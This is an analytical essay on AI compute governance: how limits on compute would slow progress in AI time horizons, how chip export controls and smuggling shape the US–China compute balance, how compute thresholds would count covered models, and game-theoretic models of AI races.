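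The estimated γ is about 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. In the full model, ten times the R&D compute has a larger effect because the extra experiments also improve the algorithms. An earlier estimate for OpenAI, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, puts λ/β at about 0.95. This raises the exponent to 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or roughly 0.89, and makes the horizon 7.7 times as long. In logarithms, nearly half of the predicted effect comes through improved algorithms, and the comparison of Llama and Qwen can't test that part because it holds the algorithms fixed. This is a serious gap for policymakers, since a rule on compute might fail to close that channel.

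Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own forecast of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models that complete one-month tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay grows to seven years at 80 percent reliability because the 80 percent horizon lags behind the 50 percent horizon, so more of its growth happens after compute growth slows. If the shortfall among the largest models means that γ declines as compute grows, the delays are longer still, and one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

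OpenAI's growth slows in this projection without any new law. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects a slowdown because investors prefer to commit money in stages and larger projects take longer to complete. A limit on compute would therefore reduce growth by less than the past trend suggests. If a developer's compute would otherwise only triple each year, a rule that holds it to doubling cuts the growth of the horizon by 37 percent, rather than the 50 percent implied by the past trend.

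### A month-long task, with and without a limit

METR's figures from late 2026 show what the formula means in calendar time. METR estimates a horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

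A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Getting there from 27 hours takes log₂(167/27) = 2.63 doublings:

Full growth: 2.63 × 3.6 = 9.5 months, or early September 2027

Half growth: 2.63 × 7.2 = 18.9 months, or mid-June 2028

The limit causes a delay of about nine and a half months if it takes effect immediately and algorithmic progress slows without a lag. Whitfill and colleagues got a date of 2029 by extending the old seven-month doubling time with no limit on compute. The forecast here is earlier than that even with the delay, so the error in their baseline was larger than the effect of halving compute growth.

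The starting point is uncertain too. In the task set that METR released in January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 27-hour starting point could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Halving compute growth would then delay month-long tasks by 5 to 14 months, because the delay is proportional to the number of doublings still needed.

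The distance may be much greater for real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the 80 percent horizon with OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, and finds the estimates 33 times too long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the policymaker cares about real research tasks, and the horizon on those tasks also doubles every 3.6 months, the same limit would add another 18 months of delay. Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend, which would make the delay even longer.

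### Cutting a developer's compute to a tenth

A treaty might not only slow growth in compute but also take away most of what developers already use. A 2026 analysis estimates that cutting a company's R&D compute tenfold and holding it there would make progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Model, a simulation by the AI Futures Project. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the simulation starts from METR's time-horizon trend and adds the effect of AI on AI research. In the simulation, AI first automates all coding at a developer, a milestone called the Automated Coder. It then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill called research taste. Better coding helps less and less as compute for experiments runs short. Some parameters come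 from data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses.

The original model could not handle a sudden cut in compute without changes. It calculated a company's capability by multiplying all the training compute the company had ever used by the quality of its current software. An invented example shows the problem. A company has done 100 units of training with software of quality 1. The quality then rises to 2, and in the following year a cut limits the company to 10 units of training instead of 100.

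| How the model treats past training | Capability after a year |
|---|---|
| Cuts the past total to a tenth as well | (10 + 10) × 2 = 40 |
| Keeps the past total and applies the new software to all of it | (100 + 10) × 2 = 220 |
| Adds up each year's training at the quality of its own time | 100 × 1 + 10 × 2 = 120 |

The first method overstates the slowdown. It implies that the company has less than half the capability it had before, even though it still has its best model. The second understates the slowdown, because a new algorithm can't improve a training run that finished years ago. The 2026 analysis uses the third method, under which the company would have reached 300 without the cut.

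In symbols, capability K grows by a flow of training T, with each unit worth the current software quality S:

dK/dt = T × S, so the growth rate of K is T × S / K

When T falls tenfold, the growth rate of capability immediately falls tenfold too. It then partly recovers, because software is now improving faster than capability, which raises T × S / K until the two grow at the same rate.

Software follows the same kind of law as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. Its growth rate is research effort divided by S^b, where b plays the part of β. Let k be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and let N be the slowdown factor once the recovery is over. Comparing the two paths at the moment when each reaches the same capability gives

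N = k × (S_cut / S_full)^b

The company with less compute has less research effort, and it also needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas. The growth rate T × S / K supplies a second equation. K is the same on both paths and T is ten times smaller on one of them, so N = 10 × S_full / S_cut. Putting this into the first equation gives N = k × (10/N)^b, and therefore

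N = (k × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

The formula matches the limits stated in the analysis at both extremes. If ideas never get harder to find, b is zero and the slowdown is k. If they get harder extremely fast, software can't make up for the lost hardware, and the slowdown approaches the full tenfold.

If k = 4 and b = 1, values chosen for illustration, then N = √40 ≈ 6.3, and at any given capability the restricted company has software about 1.6 times as good as it would have needed without the restriction. With k = 2 and b = 0.5 the slowdown is 3.4, and with k = 6 and b = 1 it is 7.7. So the published interval covers quite different views of AI research. Simulations with the median parameters give slowdowns between 5.2 and about 6, depending on how capable AI is when compute is cut.

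The sixfold figure compares the cut with a path on which compute and labour are frozen at the moment of the cut, not with business as usual. It therefore measures the effect of losing nine tenths of the chips on top of a freeze. The freeze alone may matter nearly as much. In one run of the AI Futures Model, with parameters that one of its creators favours, halting compute growth at the start of 2027 delays the Automated Coder from 2030 to 2039, so a wait of three years becomes twelve. The two effects come from different parameters and dates, so multiplying them would be careless, but the total delay against ordinary growth is clearly more than sixfold in this model.

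The analysis treats AI development as one continuous training run, so it underestimates the delay for a company that had to start again from scratch on a tenth of the compute. It also assumes that the company cuts experiments, automated researchers and training in equal proportion, whereas a real company would protect whichever mattered most and lose less time than estimated.

The inputs are a bigger worry. Most of the uncertainty in N comes from the current rate of software progress, which the analysis puts at perhaps tenfold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5-fold, with a confidence interval from about 2 to 37. The other important input is how strongly research effort responds to experiment compute, which the AI Futures Project obtained by polling AI researchers.

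### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

The two models use the same law for software but differ on the inputs to research. With b set at 1, if only compute matters, k is about 8.9 and the slowdown from a tenfold cut is 9.4. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version with human researchers, in which research effort is E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is labour and α is about 0.67 at OpenAI. In that version, k is about 2.1 and the slowdown is 4.5. The estimate of 6 lies between these slowdowns, and their difference shows that the size of the delay depends heavily on how far researchers, human or artificial, can make up for experiments they can no longer run.

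In the version with researchers, halving the growth of compute still reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent, even though labour has two thirds of the weight in research. The reduction is this large because OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute, and because training compute also lengthens the horizon directly.

AI agents could change this, because a company can add them much faster than it can hire people. The table applies the same equations to the month-long task, with compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year. The 45 and 50 percent figures are published. The other two rows are calculated from the same parameters, and the tenfold growth in labour is an invented figure.

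| What drives algorithmic progress | Fall in horizon growth | Delay to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute alone | 50% | 9.5 months |
| Compute and human staff | 45% | 7.7 months |
| Compute and a workforce, mostly AI, that grows tenfold a year | 28% | 3.6 months |
| Nothing that the limit affects | 26% | 3.3 months |

The third row probably understates the limit's effect. It assumes that the AI workforce keeps growing tenfold a year under the limit, even though AI agents run on the same scarce chips. Its equation also lets enough labour make up for any loss of compute. But if an idea has to work in a large training run before anyone can trust it, a thousand more agents will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas.

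Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers whether AI progress could speed itself up once AI does all AI research. The outcome depends on a parameter r, which falls as improvements get harder to find and as researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Software progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The OpenAI estimates give a rough equivalent of 0.67 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64, assuming that compute is fixed and each doubling of software is worth one doubling of AI labour. At that value, progress under a compute freeze would dwindle. But if better software also makes AI better at choosing which experiments to run, as in the AI Futures Model, each doubling is worth more and r could pass 1. A limit on compute would then delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

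The most direct evidence comes from inside a developer, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiments already holds progress back.

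It is much weaker evidence about a world with a limit on compute, because Anthropic was rapidly adding compute over the same period. METR had no decisive evidence about what caused the speed-up, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check the judgement, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

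### Whether proportionality has already failed

If the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, a faster horizon trend requires faster compute growth. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month pace. Compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate in Whitfill and colleagues' data, so under this assumption R&D compute should now also be growing about tenfold a year.

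Growth in chip sales, by contrast, has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

This is weaker evidence against proportionality than it looks, because quarterly sales measure the chips that all buyers add, while the model concerns the chips that one developer uses for research and training. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's grew about fourfold.

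OpenAI's own figures are harder to reconcile with tenfold growth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that the company's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. R&D's share of the total fell to roughly half in 2025, so R&D compute grew less than fourfold that year.

Anthropic may come closer. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled in one quarter of 2026, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, although some of the increase may reflect the high rent on one data centre. Newer chips have also improved more at running agents than their raw processing power suggests. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Running agents is a large part of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so compute for that kind of training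 may have grown faster than chip counts suggest.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described the tenfold pace early in 2026 and predicted that it would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. While a developer raises that share from 2 percent to 40 percent, the horizon can grow much faster than total compute, but the developer can make that increase only once. METR's November figures do not show the pace easing yet.

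Proportionality therefore doesn't seem to describe the past two years, at least at OpenAI, though it may still hold over a decade. The effect of a limit on compute depends on what caused the extra speed. If the cause was the shift to reinforcement learning, the pace will fall back by itself, and some of the slowdown after a new rule would have happened anyway. If the cause was AI doing research, the pace may last, and the third row of the table is a better guide than the first.

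### When the policy changes the relation

All of these models assume that relations estimated before a policy will still hold after it. The economist Robert Lucas criticised this assumption in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. He argued that the relations economists measure result from people's behaviour, which changes when the rules change. For example, low unemployment had gone together with high inflation for years, and some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But the pattern had depended on workers and companies not expecting the inflation. Once they expected it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

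The estimates of γ, λ, β and α all come from a period when developers' compute grew every year, which gave them good reason to choose methods that use a lot of it. Under a limit, they would look for research that needs fewer experiments. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that it leaves out this shift, and partly for this reason, one of its creators expects somewhat faster progress than the model predicts.

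Companies would also move compute between uses. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025. If a rule halved its total compute, OpenAI could keep its R&D compute intact by serving no customers. It could hardly afford to do that, but it could shift some compute from customers to R&D. A model that assumes fixed shares would halve R&D compute along with the total.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that leaving researchers out of the main model does little harm, because investment pays for both chips and staff, so growth in both should slow together. That is reasonable if investors lose confidence. But if a law restricts only chips, companies could spend the money on more researchers instead, and growth in research staff would speed up as growth in compute slowed. The same equation would then fit a market slump but overstate the effect of the law. It could instead understate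 the effect if investors expected worse to come and withdrew the money for salaries as well.

The critique matters most for drastic policies. If a developer's compute triples each year instead of quadrupling, its researchers will work much as they do now, and the estimated relations should hold reasonably well. A permanent tenfold cut is far outside the data, and the estimate of a sixfold slowdown depends on research effort responding to compute in the same way across that whole range. A developer could test this by giving similar research teams very different compute budgets for a year and comparing what they discover. This would replace a poll of researchers with a measurement, though it wouldn't capture how the whole industry would act under a treaty.

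## Projections of chip supply and of which models a rule would cover

The growth models start from a given cut in compute. Whether an export ban would really deprive anyone of that much compute is a separate question, and analysts answer it by counting chips. For a country under export controls, the count has four terms:

new compute = domestic production + legal imports + smuggled chips + rented capacity abroad

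Chips vary widely in performance, so analysts multiply the number of each type by its performance relative to a reference chip. The usual references are Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and its newer B300, which performs like about 3.8 H100s. To compare export rules, analysts change the quantities that each rule affects and recalculate the totals. If they add chips that a Chinese company rents from an American one to China's total, they have to subtract them from the American total.

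### A worked example for 2026

In October 2025 the US government was considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a chip with half the power of the B300 at about half the price. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated how nine possible decisions would divide the chips made in 2026. It assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s and Chinese companies 0.167 million. It also assumed that the United States would get three quarters of the American chips that did not go to China, and its partners the rest.

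Under a ban that nobody evades, the United States gets 75 percent of the 6.89 million chips American companies produce, or 5.17 million, which is 31 times China's 0.167 million. If smugglers divert 4 percent of American output, China gains 0.276 million, for a total of 0.443 million, and the ratio falls to 11.7. If Nvidia instead sells China 26 percent of its planned output of 4.34 million, China gains 1.13 million and the ratio falls to 4.

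These figures assume that chipmakers build extra chips to meet Chinese demand. If they can't, every chip for China is one fewer for other buyers, and the American total falls. The table shows both cases, in millions of B300-equivalents.

| American chips that reach China | Number | China's total | US advantage if makers add output | US advantage if output is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.17 | 31 | 31 |
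| 4% of all output, smuggled | 0.28 | 0.44 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.13 | 1.30 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 1.95 | 2.12 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all planned output | 3.10 | 3.27 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The last column is probably the better guide at present, because memory chips are so scarce that even Nvidia is cutting the memory in next year's flagship chip.

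The headline figure of 31 is sensitive to estimates of Chinese chip production because its denominator is very small. Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s this year, or about 232,000 B300s. Adding half as much again for other Chinese designers, as the Institute for Progress does, gives 348,000 B300s. The advantage under a perfect ban then drops from 31 to 15, while the advantage with sales of 26 percent of Nvidia's output drops only from 4 to 3.5. The gap between the two policies is still large, but it is about half what the institute reported.

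The institute also leaves out rented chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's compute by more than 60 percent. Adding 60 percent to China's total in the smuggling row and subtracting the same chips from the American total would cut the advantage from 11.7 to about 7.

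### What Huawei can make

Forecasts of domestic production depend mostly on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei's foreign stockpile should run out in 2026, and the United States restricts both the memory and the machines for making it. Epoch AI therefore splits Nvidia's lead into two factors, how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, the calculation would be:

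2026: 73 times the memory × 2.7 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 200

2028: 11 times the memory × 9 times the compute per gigabyte ≈ 100

On this projection, Huawei makes the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach only about 11 percent. Controls on memory seem to matter most now, because memory is the tighter limit. By 2028, the weakness of Huawei's chips, which comes largely from the ban on advanced lithography machines, limits it nearly as much.

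*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar result from Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps. In its high case, Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but their combined computing power still falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. McGuire also estimates that selling China 3 million H200s, a relative of the H100 with more memory, would give it more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

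The published projections broadly agree that Chinese chip production will stay small for several years and that the number of American chips reaching China matters much more. But they draw on the same few industry analysts and company roadmaps, so an error in those sources would affect all of them.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. These come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about half were in servers that Supermicro employees allegedly diverted. Epoch AI lowers this count because some claims may be false or overstated, then scales it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

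The second method multiplies the number of sellers inside China by how much each one sells, which gives 700,000. Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate a total of 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

The first method's estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate, which comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate is one in eight, the estimate doubles. Averaging the two methods gives a narrower interval than either method alone, which is justified only if their errors are largely unrelated.

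The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still fairly small but would grow, and that forecast has held up well. CNAS later estimated that 140,000 chips had reached China in 2024, and the Institute for Progress derived its 4 percent share from that number. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, about 3.5 percent of the institute's figure for American output that year. Smuggling seems to have grown roughly in step with production, so it was reasonable to assume a constant share.

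In the largest known leak, Huawei used a proxy company to get about 3 million processor dies, the silicon at the heart of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that they were equivalent to around 1 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled chips. An analyst who counted only finished chips at the border would have missed these dies and underestimated how many chips Huawei could assemble.

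### What happened when Washington relaxed the rules

The Trump administration turned down the B30A but announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200. McGuire's figure of 3 million chips was an assumption rather than a prediction, but other analysts did expect heavy demand. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million chips over the following year if exports were unrestricted.

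Very few of these chips reached China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $40,000 each, the low end of reported H200 prices, that is 60,000 chips, or 2 percent of McGuire's 3 million. About 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

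The Institute for Progress and McGuire both considered the possibility that Beijing would block the chips, and dismissed it. Beijing was already blocking a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025. The Institute for Progress expected such restrictions to be short-lived, or to shrink if Beijing cared about falling further behind, and McGuire called them "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing may still be holding out for something better, but the restrictions have now lasted more than a year, against the wishes of China's own technology companies. The analysts seem to have been roughly right about chip production but wrong about how the Chinese government would act.

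Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to AsiaOne, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says each may buy up to 100,000 chips. That is at most about 1 million H200s, each with roughly the processing power of an H100, so the licences allowed China to buy about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China actually received an amount closer to the rows for a ban in the earlier table. The effect of relaxing a control depends on how the other side uses the permission, which the accounting takes as an input.

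Chinese companies may be using some of the missing chips outside the mainland, where James reports that most of each buyer's allowance had to stay. They could also rent American chips abroad, largely legally. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this, requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). King's estimate therefore describes conditions before the rule, and there is no evidence yet of how much the rule will change them.

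The production forecasts had a mixed record. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000, which matches McGuire's high case. However, many of those chips contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory that Huawei had stockpiled, so the department may have been closer on what Chinese factories could make on their own. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because Huawei's computing power in 2026 works out to just under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

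### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, uses the count of chips to forecast how far American AI models will be ahead of Chinese ones. In its first scenario, the United States tightens its export controls on chips, closes off smuggling and the use of overseas data centres, and stops Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones ("distillation"). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic assumes that AI will be transforming economies and militaries by then, so even a year's lead would matter a great deal. It gives no probability for either scenario.

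Anthropic has a stake in this because it competes with Chinese developers and buys chips that would be scarcer if Chinese companies could buy them too. That is a reason to check the steps in the paper's reasoning, though it doesn't make the paper wrong.

The step from chips to months of lead is the weakest. If a country's lead depends only on compute, and leading developers' compute quadruples each year, a country with five times as much compute is log 5 / log 4 = 1.16 years ahead, or 14 months. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in AI supercomputers at about fivefold in 2025, yet Anthropic puts the current American lead at "at least several months". With 11 times as much compute, the figure Anthropic cites for a world with stricter controls, the same calculation gives 21 months, well within Anthropic's forecast range. The forecast therefore looks reasonable if the lead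 depends only on compute, but that apparently isn't the case now.

Anthropic says Chinese companies make up the difference through distillation and illicit access to chips. If so, closing both channels could produce the long lead expected from chip supply. But following may also be easier than going first, in which case China would stay closer than its chip supply would suggest, whatever Washington does. National totals can also mislead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the key question is whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one leading developer. A country with a fifth of America's chips could still equip one company as well as any American one.

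Chinese developers might have been level or ahead without the controls, so the small gap in models does not by itself show that the controls failed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew wide attention in early 2025 with its cheap and capable models. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes the company's success partly to failures in how the United States implemented earlier controls, and concludes that controls can at best slow China's efforts.

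The larger problem with the paper is its choice of scenarios. Several policies change together, so comparing the scenarios can't show the effect of any one policy. Anthropic also leaves out the two combinations that would count against its advice, one in which the US tightens the controls and China still catches up, and one in which the US relaxes them and keeps its lead. The H200 decision had roughly the second result for compute.

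### Whether controls speed up Chinese chip-making

The main argument against the controls is that they give China a reason to build its own chip industry. AI Central, a newsletter, argues that each time Washington revoked and restored access, Chinese planners learned that they could not rely on American chips. By the time the rules eased in January 2026, Beijing had already committed money to its own industry, including a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund launched in May 2024. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang made a related commercial argument in April 2026, telling an interviewer that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States.

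Epoch AI describes how export controls could help Huawei improve its chips and software. The controls push Chinese AI developers to use Huawei's chips, and the developers find faults in its software. Huawei fixes the faults and learns what its next chip needs, so more developers can use it. This process has hardly begun. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

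Anthropic replies that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls, which is true but doesn't show that the controls added nothing. A better reply is that Huawei can't get enough memory to meet existing demand, so more customers would not let it make more chips this year. The extra demand could justify more factories, though, which would matter around 2030.

The events of 2026 also weaken the argument that American sales would have held back Huawei by taking its customers, because Beijing could refuse the chips, and did. China would probably have protected its chipmakers with or without American controls on chips. Those controls also limit China's chip supply less than they appear to, since a ban deprives China only of the chips it would have let in. The controls on manufacturing equipment are different, because China wants the machines and can't yet make them.

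### How many models a threshold would cover

Governments also use compute to decide which models a rule covers. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast how many models such thresholds would cover. They estimate the total compute available for AI, subtract the share used to run models, and divide the rest among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. With 90 percent confidence, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

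They also consider thresholds set as a fraction of the largest model's compute. A rule covering every model that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one would capture about 15 new models a year, and that number would stay roughly stable. A threshold of about a thirtieth would capture 21 or 22 a year.

On these figures, a fixed threshold would cover more new models each year, unlike one set as a fraction of the largest model. If the largest model this year used 10²⁶ operations, a threshold of 10²⁵ is a tenth of that and covers about 15 of this year's models. If the largest model grows fourfold a year, next year's uses 4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the same threshold is a fortieth of that and covers at least 21 or 22 models. The forecast of 103 to 306 models is a running total, so it isn't directly comparable with an annual count. Even 15 models a year would add up to 60 in four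 years if none left the list.

A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it exempts models that would once have counted as dangerous. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, 3.5-fold a year, implies that a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 8 × 10²⁴ in two years. That is just below a fixed threshold of 10²⁵, while the moving threshold would by then have risen to 1.6 × 10²⁶, about twenty times what the capability would require. Both kinds of threshold eventually fail to catch a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the moving one fails sooner. A moving threshold makes more sense if the worry is the unknown risks of the most advanced models.

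Kumar and Manning's method assumes that developers will keep choosing model sizes as they did before the rules existed. But a developer can avoid a fixed line by stopping training just short of it, or by using less compute in training and more each time the model answers a question. A moving line is harder to avoid because it depends on rivals' unpublished training runs, but for the same reason a developer may not know whether the law applies until it has finished training. If a cap on compute froze the size of the largest training run, smaller developers would catch up, and the number of models covered by a moving line would start to rise from its stable 15 a year.

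## Models and games of how states and companies would respond

Analysts wrongly expected China to buy millions of H200s because they misjudged how Beijing would react to the new rule. Companies bound by an AI rule may comply, move work abroad or speed up whatever is still legal, and rivals not bound by it may hurry to take their place. Game theorists derive these reactions from each side's interests, while in exercises players act them out.

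Reactions can also make a rule work better than expected. Suppose the country that leads in AI stops improving its models while a rival six months behind carries on. If the rival relied only on its own research, it would catch up in six months. But followers also copy, and a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month. The follower then catches a leader that has stopped after

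T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

If copying supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. However, the paper takes both durations from the AI Futures Project's judgement and infers the 80 percent from them, so that figure is not evidence about any real country.

In the same paper's simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk in the leading country lowers that country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall chance of one. The ceiling delays the leader most when its models are very capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous stage.

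### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

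A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after any disaster. If a rival succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, so all teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se. In return, it accepts an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

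se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, this gives complete safety and no risk of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 in this example. Weak teams take more risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the second team has to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. That stops being worthwhile once the leader cuts its own safety to Δ/e, so the leader cuts it that far and wins. The table gives the risk of disaster with e = 1 and μ = 2.

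| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safe. In this example the first effect is larger on average, so more information raises the danger. Based on the model, a policy might aim to reduce enmity or limit the number of teams. Halving enmity lowers the last two averages to 19 and 23 percent, while having five teams instead of two raises all three, to 60, 67 and 67 percent.

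The highest score always wins in this model, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If the two sides' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high. In the case they plot, the switch comes at m = 6, where a side with a lead of 0.25 wins 82 percent of the time. With no luck at all, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk in that case at about 49 percent either way, so disclosure would hardly matter.

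A law that made companies publish what their models can do might therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is high when researchers know which steps remain, as American and British scientists did with the atomic bomb by 1942. Secrecy has dangers too. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

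### Where a penalty helps and where it harms

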